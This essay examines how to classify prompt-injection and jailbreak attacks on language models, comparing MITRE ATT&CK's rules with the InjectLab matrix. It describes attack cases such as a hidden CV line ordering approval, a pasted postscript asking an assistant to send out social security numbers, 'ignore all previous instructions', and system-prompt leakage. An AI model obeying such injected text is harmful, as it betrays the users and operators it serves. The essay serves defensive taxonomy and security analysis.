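# A tactic-and-technique matrix for natural-language attacks on AI models

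## What an attack matrix is, and what an attack in plain language is

An attack matrix is a table that sorts the things attackers do to computer systems. Each column is a goal an attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as gaining a first foothold in a company's network, and the cells below it list the known ways of achieving that goal. The most widely used matrix is MITRE ATT&CK, which the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains and provides for free. Security researchers are now building similar schemes for attacks in plain language, in which the attacker writes sentences that an AI model reads and acts on, without exploiting a flaw in any code. InjectLab is a matrix for these attacks alone, and PIAtlas is a taxonomy that sorts them by how their text is built.

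### The vocabulary of ATT&CK

According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK began in 2013 in a research project called FMX. The researchers wanted to know whether data collected from individual machines could reveal intruders already inside a Windows network, and they needed a list of intruders' habits to test their sensors against. The catalogue now also covers macOS, Linux, cloud services and mobile phones.

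Suppose an attacker emails a fake invoice to an accounts clerk, who opens the attachment and unknowingly installs a program that gives the attacker control of the computer. ATT&CK describes this event at four levels. The *tactic* is the attacker's reason for acting, here Initial Access, which means getting into the network. The *technique* is how the attacker does this, here Phishing. A *sub-technique* is a narrower form of the technique, such as phishing by attachment, which ATT&CK lists separately from phishing by link. The *procedure* is what a particular attacker actually did, with this invoice and this program, and ATT&CK records procedures only from real use.

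An intruder who controls the clerk's computer may next want passwords. Getting them is another tactic, Credential Access, and one technique for it is dumping stored credentials. In MITRE's example of a procedure, the attacker uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to insert code into the process that handles logins, and then reads passwords out of its memory. Even in an ordinary intrusion, then, one procedure can fall under several techniques, in this case using PowerShell, injecting code into a process and dumping credentials.

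An intruder may move through the columns out of order, skipping some tactics and returning to others as the goal changes. MITRE contrasts this with the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into ordered phases.

MITRE draws the matrix's entries mostly from public incident reports and updates them twice a year, applying its own criteria for new techniques. Defenders use the matrix mainly as a common language. When an analyst reports an incident in ATT&CK's terms, other companies can compare it with their own incidents. A security team can mark every cell for which it has a working alarm and see which cells are left blank, and testers who play the attacker can choose techniques to rehearse. All of these uses depend on different analysts filing the same event in the same cell.

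### What a language model reads

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, which is called the *context*. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as "a single continuous stream of tokens", in which the developer's instructions, the user's questions, retrieved web pages and the model's reasoning follow one another.

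A simple case comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A recruiter's tool gives a model the instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and then supplies each candidate's CV. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, the paper that introduces PIAtlas, write such a context as

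C = (s, u, d)

Here s is the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, and u is the user's message, such as the recruiter's question about which applicants to call. The data, d, consists of the CVs in this case. In other applications it may include web pages, retrieved documents, tool results, messages from other AI agents or notes from a memory. The developer intends the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material to work on.

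All three parts nevertheless reach the model as one text. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer from the security company HiddenLayer, describes how this works. The software splits each message into tokens, then joins the messages using special tokens that mark where each one starts and ends and whose it is. These markers have numbers outside the ordinary vocabulary (128,001 and higher in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens), so a user who types the same characters normally produces plain text instead of a marker. Developers then train the model on many conversations in this format until it answers users instead of merely continuing their text. They also train it on examples in which users try to get around the system prompt and the responses still follow it, and from these the model learns to rank its sources. This ranking is a learned tendency, and Yeung calls such safeguards "probabilistic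 rather than absolute".

### Tiers of authority

Developers publish the ranking of instructions they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has six levels: root, system, developer, user, guideline and no authority. Root rules come only from the document itself, and no message can override them. Guidelines are defaults, such as avoiding swearing, that a user can switch off indirectly, for example by asking for a realistic pirate character. Otherwise, an instruction's level generally depends on the channel it arrives through. Damianakis and Psounis condensed several companies' documents into a similar ranking, and the two correspond as follows.

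| Text | Part of C | Tier in Damianakis and Psounis | Level in OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model maker's fixed rules | outside C | Absolute | Root |
| The provider's system prompt | s | Full | System |
| The application developer's prompt | s | High | Developer |
| The end user's message | u | Medium | User |
| The model's own earlier replies | not assigned | Low or none | No authority |
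| Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages | d | None | No authority |
| Text quoted inside a user's message | u | None | No authority |

By default, text from a lower tier of the ladder must not override an instruction from a higher one, however commanding it sounds. If two instructions are on the same tier, the later one applies. Text with no authority of its own can also gain some from a higher-tier instruction. If a user asks the assistant to follow the steps on a company's wiki page, the page's instructions count, at least until they look suspicious. In OpenAI's example, an intruder has altered the page to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, and the assistant should stop and ask.

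Another of OpenAI's examples shows why wording alone does little to identify an attack. A developer has set up a mathematics tutor that must give hints and never the full solution. A ninth-grade pupil types "ignore all previous instructions" and asks the tutor to solve the problem step by step. The right response is another hint, because the earlier instructions are the developer's. Under the same-level rule, a user who wrote the same words to cancel their own request would be changing their mind.

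Damianakis and Psounis point out that these ladders are not a standard. Companies rank the model's earlier replies differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, speaks of three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. The ladders also describe intended behavior, which models don't always follow. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match the document, partly because training can never cover every situation. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which researchers moved an instruction from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. These results don't show whether the model failed to detect the role or detected it but didn't apply the ranking.

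### Direct and indirect injection

A *prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places text in the context so that the model follows that text instead of the instructions from the application or the user. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and writes the text into u. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker is a third party whose text arrives in d. For example, a job candidate who never uses the recruiter's tool might add a hidden line to a CV, telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application.

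Damianakis and Psounis also state the attacker's problem formally. Let x be the attacker's text, R the model's response to the context once x is in it, and O the attacker's objective. JUDGE(R, O) is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the response meets that objective in violation of the application's policy. The attacker then looks for the x that makes

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true]

as large as possible. It is a probability because a model can answer the same context differently on different occasions. An attack that fails nine times and works on the tenth has still worked, which is one way in which these attacks differ from a flaw that code either has or lacks.

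Text in d can take effect in the same way even with no attacker. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of blog posts by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a chatbot built on the documentation of one of his programs. Asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil, because the system had searched the documentation for relevant passages and found release notes with a sample command that told a model to pretend to be one.

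An attack in pasted text can count as either direct or indirect. OpenAI describes a user who copies an article on productivity into a message without noticing a postscript that asks the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and send them elsewhere. This attack is direct if classified by position, since the text is in u, but indirect if classified by authorship, since the user is the victim. Anyone using a scheme that records only "direct" or "indirect" has to state whether it classifies attacks by position or authorship.

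### Injection and jailbreaking

A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. People often use the word interchangeably with prompt injection, but according to Damianakis and Psounis, a jailbreak is defined by its goal and target, and an injection by how the attack works. An attack can therefore be either one without being the other.

In the well-known "grandma" request, a user wraps a question about making napalm in a sentimental story about a grandmother. When it goes to a model with no system prompt, the request is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no trusted instructions for it to override. An email that tells a digital assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outsider is an injection but not a jailbreak. Models aren't trained to refuse ordinary work like forwarding sales figures, and the only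 problem with the request is its source.

Willison argued in a March 2024 post that an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. He thinks the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters to anyone buying protection, since a filter trained on jailbreaks may block the grandmother prompt but miss the injection in the email. In his view, the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, while the harm from an injection depends on what the application can access and do.

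He also grants that the two overlap a good deal. Many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and text that overrides those rules is both an injection and a jailbreak. Three published schemes draw the boundary in different places, so their totals of "prompt injections" would not be comparable. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of security risks many developers follow, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role. Damianakis and Psounis leave out collections of harmful requests that have no developer's rules to override.

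### The name and the quarrel over it

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked it to translate a text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such a trick. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". Researchers at the security company Preamble had found the weakness earlier that year and called it "command injection", according to McHugh, who works there.

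Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A poorly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor can type SQL where a name should go and add their own command, even one that deletes a table. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and others for data. He soon learned that one version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 he thought such a fix was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the day.

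David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. The fix for SQL injection works because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so the weakness may never go away completely.

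This slightly oversimplifies current chat models, since the special tokens that Yeung describes do mark which channel each message came from. But the argument still holds, because nothing guarantees that the model will act on those tokens. Tests of published defences also support it. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking, using attacks that adapt to the defence. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the twelve had originally reported near-zero success for attackers. Willison, who summarised the work, adds that the 500 participants in a competition run for the study defeated every defence.

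David C proposes replacing the SQL comparison with a view of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit what it achieves. This means using ordinary software to restrict the system's actions whatever the model outputs, and giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has. McHugh accepts this as advice on defence but keeps the SQL comparison for the narrower purpose of breaking an attack into parts and naming them.

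David C also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase them. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different fifty-token texts. Yet McHugh complains that most write-ups still record an injection as the exact string that worked, whereas an exploit developer asked about a classic software flaw would list its working parts. Two analysts with different strings have no agreed way to decide whether they are looking at the same technique.

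## What MITRE's own rules ask of a new category

MITRE's staff have to decide whether two attacks belong to the same technique every time they update ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised March 2020) explains when a newly observed behavior deserves its own entry, though it describes the process as "as much of an art as it is a science". Strom and colleagues also offer the paper as a guide for people building similar catalogues in other fields, which makes it a reasonable standard for a matrix of language attacks.

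### Three principles

MITRE writes every entry from the attacker's point of view, whereas many other security models start from what the defender wants to protect or score how serious a flaw is. The attacker's purpose can decide how MITRE classifies an event. Deleting files to hide evidence is Indicator Removal, while deleting them to cripple a company is Data Destruction, though the two deletions can look the same on the machine. An analyst therefore has to judge what the intruder wanted, which may not be clear from a log.

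The entries also have to rest on observed use. Strom and colleagues distinguish four grades of evidence:

- *Reported*: public sources describe attackers using the behavior.
- *Reported, non-public*: the reports of use are private, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- *Underreported*: attackers probably use it, but little information gets out.
- *Unreported*: researchers have published it, and nobody knows of an attacker using it.

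MITRE can still admit an unreported technique if it looks useful to attackers and they seem likely to adopt it. MITRE has also relaxed this standard in response to demand. Its *Updates* (2019), the release notes for that October, acknowledge that a lack of public incident reports made the new cloud section difficult to build. Outside contributors supplied almost all of the section's ideas for techniques.

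The remaining principle concerns the level of detail. The Cyber Kill Chain gives an attack's broad phases but doesn't show which actions an attacker takes or which defences would stop them. An exploit database records flaws in particular programs without showing when an attacker would use them. Strom and colleagues place a technique between the two, at a level where one defence can address many attacks. For language attacks, a collection of working strings corresponds to the exploit database. The label "prompt injection" is much broader, and anyone designing a matrix has to decide how finely to divide it.

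### Two worked decisions

When MITRE's staff find a new behavior, they can create a technique, add a sub-technique to an existing one, or expand an existing entry to include it. They compare the behavior with related techniques on six factors. Strom and colleagues work through two examples: process injection, in which an intruder hides code inside a running program, and SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after. Their notes correspond roughly to the six factors as follows.

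| Factor | What MITRE compares | Process injection | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the behavior achieves | Hiding code, or gaining another program's permissions | Mostly, getting into a web server that faces the internet |
| Actions | How the attacker performs it | Loads code into a harmless running program and makes it run | Sends input that a database executes as a command, usually with an automated tool |
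| Use | Who uses it, and how their use differs | Many groups | Known against outward-facing servers, with few reports inside networks |
| Requirements | What it needs or affects | An ordinary feature of Windows and Linux | A flaw in a web application's code |
| Detection | What defenders must monitor | Running programs and their interactions, in real time | Network traffic, web logs and database logs |
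| Mitigations | What prevents it | Only partial measures, because legitimate software uses the same feature | Secure programming |

MITRE made process injection its own technique, with the variants as sub-techniques, because loading code into a running program differs enough from related methods. Those methods usually write a file to disk or start a new program, which gives defenders different chances to notice them.

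MITRE made SQL injection a detail of Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique of breaking in through a flaw in software that anyone on the internet can reach. Strom and colleagues call SQL injection a predominant vulnerability, but they saw it as one way to exploit a flaw, and its many forms don't differ fundamentally in how defenders detect or prevent them. Readers who want finer distinctions can find them in other catalogues, such as OWASP's.

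The two decisions also differ in a way that matters for language attacks, since process injection misuses a feature that legitimate software needs, while SQL injection depends on a programmer's mistake.

### Prompt injection under the six factors

The factor of *actions* fairly clearly separates prompt injection from exploiting an application and from phishing. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes text and a model acts on it as an instruction, whereas exploiting an application requires faulty code and phishing requires deceiving a person. Either of these existing categories could still arguably be the parent. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, but adds that some experts find it closer to social engineering because it tricks its target in plain language. ATT&CK also has an entry that sounds suitable. According to Positive Technologies'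 *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), MITRE created a general Social Engineering technique in April 2026 for manipulation through any communication channel, such as email, phone calls or a helpdesk.

However, grouping manipulated models with manipulated staff would be odd, because the usual remedy for staff is to train them to be suspicious.

The comparison with SQL injection also fails because language models are meant to follow instructions in text. Prompt injection therefore resembles process injection, because in both the attacker misuses a feature the defender can't simply remove.

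*Mitigations* support the same conclusion. In a June 2026 report covered by Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026), OWASP argues that the weakness comes from how language models read text and that no patch has closed it. The NCSC also cites how models read text when it argues against the comparison with SQL injection. MITRE's rules allow an entry for a technique that has no complete fix, since the technique's page can record that mitigation may not be possible.

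Direct and indirect injection have different *requirements*. A direct attacker needs access to the application, while an indirect attacker needs only a place to leave text that the system will later read.

*Detection* is less clear. Defenders need a record of what entered the context and what the system did next. Ordinary network monitoring doesn't supply one, which favours a separate entry. But no particular wording reliably marks an attack. MITRE has had a similar difficulty with ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Both intruders and technicians use it, and Strom and colleagues suggest that recording its use may be enough, without raising an alarm each time.

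Evidence of *use* has grown recently. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a known threat group putting a prompt injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. A month earlier, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. These cases meet MITRE's standard for prompt injection as a whole, but they provide much less evidence for narrower categories, many of which researchers know mainly from their own tests.

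It can also be unclear who counts as an attacker. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had been doing so as part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Although Alibaba Cloud considered this a defence, it would look like an indirect injection to the owner of one of those agents. A catalogue written from the attacker's point of view therefore has to define who the attacker is in such cases.

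The *objective* is the least helpful factor. According to MITRE's definition in ATLAS, its separate AI matrix, a prompt injection can give an attacker a first foothold, get past a model's defences or issue privileged commands, and its effects can last through a session. ATT&CK allows one technique to serve several tactics, so this variety doesn't rule out an entry, but an analyst can infer little about what the attacker wanted from knowing that an attack was a prompt injection.

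The factors give a different result for narrower categories based on wording. For example, instruction override tells a model to drop its existing instructions, while role override gives it a different identity. The actions differ, at least in how the attacker writes the text, but both can serve the same objective, need the same access, appear in the same logs and be restricted by the same limits on what the system may do. By the reasoning MITRE applied to SQL injection, both would be details of one entry, or sub-techniques at most.

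There is still a case for separating them. Strom and colleagues also ask whether testers who play the attacker would treat two behaviors separately, and a tester checking a model's safeguards may well want to try both. Evidence that a defence stops one but not the other would make that case much stronger.

### What MITRE added in October 2026

MITRE has since announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and cloud services. The announcement is in *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20 of 13 October. The matrix now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, up from 9 tactics and 96 techniques in the first public version in May 2015. Separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems have 78 techniques each.

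Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid that reproduces the new version, lists Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new techniques under Execution. It also lists a new technique under Stealth, Anti-Automation Evasion, which has two sub-techniques.

MITRE thus went further than it had with process injection, where one technique contains all the variants. It applied the requirements factor, dividing the techniques by how the attacker reaches the model, and their names don't refer to the attack's wording. Pasted text remains a problem because an analyst can file it under either technique, depending on whether position or authorship counts.

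The choice of Execution is less obvious. In the 2020 paper, that tactic covers techniques that result in "execution of adversary-controlled code". An injection that makes a coding assistant run the attacker's program fits this definition, but one that makes an email assistant forward sales figures fits only if an English sentence counts as code. The placement makes more sense if the attacker's short-term goal is to get the model to act on their text, and whatever follows is recorded under other tactics.

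Only six months earlier, prompt injection was a passing example in the changelog for version 19 from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre. It appeared in a passage on invisible Unicode characters, which attackers can use to hide text from human readers.

Attacks that use AI as a tool have been easier to fit into ATT&CK than attacks on AI models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped their activity to ATT&CK. The activity covered all 14 tactics in the version it used. Anthropic had chosen accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study can't show how often such activity fails to fit. But a phishing email written with a model's help still fits ATT&CK's existing entry for phishing. Prompt injection needed new entries because the model is the target.

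### Boundaries that move

MITRE has revised its categories repeatedly, sometimes in response to critics. A 2019 post from the security company Tripwire criticized the entries for differing too much in breadth. Masquerading covered many ways to disguise a malicious file, while spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at chosen people) had three separate entries. PowerShell had its own entry alongside a general one for Scripting, although it is a kind of scripting.

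This also caused a logical problem. MITRE listed Scripting under two tactics but listed some specific kinds of scripting under other tactics. If a specific technique can serve a goal, so can the general technique that includes it. The post attributed the problem to "ad hoc principles" and proposed a stricter structure, with explicit rules for how the categories relate.

MITRE introduced sub-techniques the next year. Its *Updates* (2020) for July record that the number of techniques fell from 266 to 156, with 272 sub-techniques below them. The new rules partly answer the complaint about scripting, since a sub-technique can add to the tactics its parent serves but need not serve all of them. Some unevenness remains, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge that certain techniques, such as intercepting two-factor authentication codes, have no natural subdivisions.

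MITRE's rules also allow each sub-technique only one parent, to keep the catalogue manageable. This would be awkward for language attacks. For example, a text that casts the model as a character with no rules both changes its role and cancels its instructions, so it could belong under either heading. An analyst can still record a single attack under several techniques.

The tactics change as well, even though Strom and colleagues expect attackers' goals to stay fairly stable. Exfiltration originally covered both gathering data and removing it from the network. MITRE later made Collection a separate tactic because the two steps have different motives, can happen at different times and give defenders separate chances to detect them. In 2019 it added Impact for attacks that damage or disrupt systems, which the matrix, built around stolen information, had not covered. In October 2020 it retired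 PRE-ATT&CK, a separate matrix for attackers' preparations, and replaced it with two tactics in the main matrix (MITRE, *Updates*, 2020).

MITRE made its largest recent change on 28 April 2026, when it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19 (*Updates*, 2026). The security company SCYTHE describes Stealth as hiding from defenders and Defense Impairment as breaking their ability to detect anything. Process injection, formerly under Defense Evasion, is now under Stealth.

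Changes like this create work for the matrix's users. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* shows customers of its security software how to find and reassign custom detection rules that use the old tactic. A company comparing its incidents from before and after April 2026 would have to reassign its records too, or it might mistake a change in the categories for a change in the attacks.

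*Just what are "tactics"?*, a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, calls MITRE's definition of tactics as "short-term, tactical adversary goals" "oddly recursive". The post argues, in the copy at Vulners, that tactics are ordinarily how leaders achieve their goals, and that MITRE really means the goals themselves. The post treats this as a minor point for ATT&CK's content but a real one for a project that promises a common language. It matters more once other people build their own matrices, because some designers of language matrices use "tactic" for a method, so two tables can sort different things under the same column heading.

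### Useful models outside ATT&CK

Strom and colleagues describe two situations in which their method can produce a valid and useful model that isn't an ATT&CK model. In one, the field has little or no evidence about real attackers, either because nobody collects it or because no attackers are active there. They suggest building control systems as a possible example. A model of such attacks might consist largely of theory and testers' work.

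The other is a field outside computer networks, even if evidence of real attacks is plentiful. The precedent is AMITT, in which the Credibility Coalition applied the method to misinformation and influence campaigns. MITRE also continues to build such models itself. iThome's *MITRE*, a Taiwanese news page, reports that in 2026 it published the Fight Fraud Framework, which divides financial fraud into tactics and techniques so that banks' fraud and security teams can share information.

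MITRE also built ATLAS for attacks on AI systems, because traditional security models don't fully capture the ways of attacking them (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). ATT&CK has also included prompt injection since October 2026, which makes sense because an email that makes a company's assistant leak files is an attack on the company's network.

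Many language attacks remain outside that scope. A user who talks a chatbot into producing forbidden text may never touch a network beyond the chat window. AMITT is a closer precedent for a matrix of such attacks because it also covers what people do through words, but its designers could draw on real campaigns. A language matrix that relies mostly on researchers' tests differs from ATT&CK in its evidence as well as its subject, and its users need to know whether each entry describes an observed attack or a possible one.

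## InjectLab, a matrix for language attacks only

*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) adapts ATT&CK to attacks that consist entirely of language. Austin Howard, a student at Western Governors University with some practical experience in security, published the matrix in April 2025 along with test prompts and a small program for using them. The matrix covers what an attacker can do by giving text to a finished model. It excludes tampering with training data and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model.

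### Six tactics and nineteen techniques

As in ATT&CK, the columns are tactics and the cells are techniques. Howard describes each tactic as "a high-level objective of the adversary during a prompt-based attack". The consultancy OwnYourAI.com lists all 19 techniques in *Enterprise AI Analysis of InjectLab*, a commentary that also advertises the firm's services. The table below uses Howard's tactics and the techniques from the consultancy's list.

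| Prefix | Tactic | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| PI | Prompt Injection | Direct Prompt Injection; Indirect Context Injection; Obfuscated Prompt Injection; Prompt Leakage via Summaries |
| RO | Role Override | Identity Swap; System Prompt Manipulation; Jailbreak Template Injection |
| EH | Execution Hijack | Plugin Abuse; Task Loop Injection; Redirected Intent |
| ID | Identity Deception | System Prompt Leak; Memory Spill; Configuration Disclosure |
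| OM | Output Manipulation | Emotion Steering; Censorship Bypass; Bias Injection |
| MA | Multi-Agent Exploitation | Cross-Agent Prompt Poisoning; Response Relay Exploit; Agent Role Misassignment |

The fourth row looks wrong, because its three techniques all concern leaks and none involves a false identity. OwnYourAI.com calls this column "Information Disclosure", which fits the techniques much better. But Howard's text calls it "Identity Deception", which has the same initials, and elsewhere mentions "identity impersonation" as one of the matrix's themes. *Guarding AI*, a blog summary from The Prompt Index, uses Howard's name and explains the tactic as misleading the model about who the user is. Either OwnYourAI.com changed the heading to suit the techniques, or Howard used different headings in different places.

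Each technique has an identifier made of its column's prefix and a number, so PI-T001 is the first technique under Prompt Injection. These identifiers are easy to read, but they tie each technique to one column. An ATT&CK identifier such as T1007 doesn't include a tactic, so MITRE can list a technique under several tactics or move it to another without renumbering it. If an InjectLab technique serves two tactics, Howard has to enter it twice or choose one tactic.

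Howard calls the 19 entries "TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures), though all of them are techniques. Howard supplies a test prompt for each one where MITRE would list procedures from real incidents, so a reader can't tell which techniques attackers have used and which ones researchers have only tried.

### What an entry contains

An entry consists of a label, a description, hints for detecting the technique and advice on preventing it. Each also has a test file in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. The file has five fields:

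- *id*: the technique's identifier
- *name*: a short description of the test
- *prompt*: the text that the tester enters as the user
- *expected output*: what a safe response should look like
- *vulnerable output*: an example of a response that shows the attack worked

Howard took the idea from Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests for ATT&CK techniques from the security company Red Canary. Defenders run the tests on their systems to find out which techniques their alarms detect. Beyer, Smith and Haag explain in *Introducing the Next Chapter of Atomic Red Team* that each test has two parts. The first describes the test and the operating systems it suits. The second specifies the tool that runs it, the commands to give, and the details that depend on the tester's network, such as the name of the target machine. With this information, a program can run the test automatically and store the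 result.

InjectLab's files have no equivalent of those local details. For a language attack, they would be the system prompt, any retrieved documents and any messages from other agents. Without this context, a test can be hard to interpret, because the same words may be an attack or an ordinary change of mind, depending on whose instructions came before.

The problem is worse for Indirect Context Injection, in which the attacker's text should arrive in a document or web page. Howard defines the prompt field as user input, and pasting that text into a chat window tests direct injection, even if the file is labeled as the indirect technique. To test indirect injection, a tester has to build an application that reads the text from somewhere else. The three multi-agent techniques also require more than a chat window, because they need at least two agents.

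The program that comes with the matrix reads the test files from a folder and shows a numbered menu, then prints the chosen prompt and copies it to the clipboard. The user pastes the prompt into a chatbot and judges the reply. The published code loads only the identifier, the name and the first prompt from each file, so the user has to open the file to see the two sample outputs and compare them with the reply.

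Even then, the samples don't amount to a rule for judging success. A model might reveal half of its system prompt, or refuse and then paraphrase it, and two testers could reasonably score either reply differently. A single attempt also shows little, because replies vary. Howard acknowledges that the program can't run tests automatically or check the responses, and considers it unsuitable for large-scale testing.

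### How Howard chose the categories

Howard reviewed research papers, existing taxonomies and testing tools, and looked for recurring patterns in published injections, leaked system prompts and user-shared jailbreaks. Howard also used the OWASP list, the ATLAS matrix, the AI vulnerability database AVID and the automated testing tool DeepTeam to help identify themes and gaps.

But Howard doesn't say how many cases the review covered, or how to decide whether two attacks are the same technique. MITRE at least gives analysts six factors to compare. Howard writes that the design "was not arbitrary", but a closing note seems fairer in describing the work as "rooted more in structured conjecture and hands-on implementation" than in formal research.

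Howard justifies a new matrix by pointing to gaps in the older schemes, but some of those gaps were smaller than Howard suggests. Howard describes the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, as mainly about algorithms and training. But Damianakis and Psounis, in a table comparing earlier taxonomies, list that edition as covering direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks, for both standalone models and agents. Howard also writes that the taxonomy from the security company Palo Alto Networks doesn't distinguish between ways of manipulating a prompt. Palo Alto Networks sorts attacks by impact, but its report also maps existing techniques to those impacts.

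The claim about MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is harder to assess because MITRE keeps revising the matrix, and its data file has reached version 2026.07. In 2025, Howard found no detailed coverage of attacks such as identity override. Damianakis and Psounis list the 2026 edition as covering direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks.

InjectLab can fall behind in the same way. Howard chose and wrote every entry by hand, with no feed of new incidents and no established process for outside submissions. Howard warns that the matrix may lag behind new techniques unless someone maintains it. Some of its sources have already changed. For example, Howard cites the April 2024 version of OWASP's list, and OWASP has since published a new one. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection is still at the top. The title suggests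 that even a well-maintained matrix would have had fairly few real attacks to draw on.

The paper reports no measurements, such as the share of models that fail a given test, and Howard doesn't check whether two analysts would put the same attack in the same cell. The detection hints are in prose, so a company would have to translate them into rules for its own monitoring software. Howard hopes that academic partners and security teams will validate the structure later.

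### Objectives that are really methods

In ATLAS, MITRE begins its description of the AI Model Access tactic by saying that the adversary is attempting to gain some level of access to a model. One can test InjectLab's headings by trying to complete the sentence "The adversary is attempting to..." for each one.

"The adversary is attempting to manipulate the output" describes a goal reasonably well, and so does "to hijack execution", if that means getting the system to take actions the attacker has chosen. "The adversary is attempting to inject a prompt" doesn't, because nobody injects a prompt for its own sake. A job candidate who hides a line in a CV, for example, wants an interview. Role Override has the same problem, because giving the model a new character is usually a way to get something it would otherwise withhold. Howard's name for Identity Deception describes a method, while the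 consultancy's name for it describes a goal. Multi-Agent Exploitation refers to the kind of system under attack, so it could involve any method or goal.

InjectLab uses the term Prompt Injection for both a goal and two of the techniques below it. Prompt Injection could be defended as a short-term goal if it means getting the model to act on the attacker's text, but ATT&CK calls that goal Execution and treats the injections as techniques.

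HiddenLayer gives a reason for the confusion in a post about APE, its taxonomy of adversarial prompts. The company found that "prompt injection" had come to describe an attack's delivery, behavior, intent, impact and technique all at once, which made the term convenient shorthand but a poor basis for classification. APE therefore records the attacker's objective separately from the techniques visible in the prompt.

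The techniques in InjectLab's first column can overlap. *Direct* and *indirect* describe how the text arrives, while *obfuscated* describes how the attacker has disguised it. If an attacker hides disguised text in a web page, an analyst could file the attack under PI-T002 or PI-T003 with equal justification.

The remaining technique in the column, Prompt Leakage via Summaries, mixes a result with a method. The attacker asks for a summary in the hope that the model will reveal its system prompt. Howard files this under Prompt Injection, although the leak is the attacker's goal. If the consultancy's list is right, the matrix also has a separate entry for System Prompt Leak, ID-T001. An analyst who sees a leaked system prompt would need to know how the attacker got it to choose between the two entries, and a leak obtained through a summary would fit both.

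Howard uses this technique to show how defenders might work with the matrix. A security engineer notices that users keep asking a chatbot about its own instructions, labels the behavior PI-T004 and sets up an alert for similar questions. The label helps because a colleague can look it up. But the alert depends on the wording of the question, and the user may just be curious about how the chatbot works. The engineer can tell from the log whether the chatbot leaked its instructions only if the log also includes its replies.

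Jailbreaks are also split across tactics, with Jailbreak Template Injection under Role Override and Censorship Bypass under Output Manipulation. A user who gives a model a reckless new character to get a forbidden answer has arguably used both techniques.

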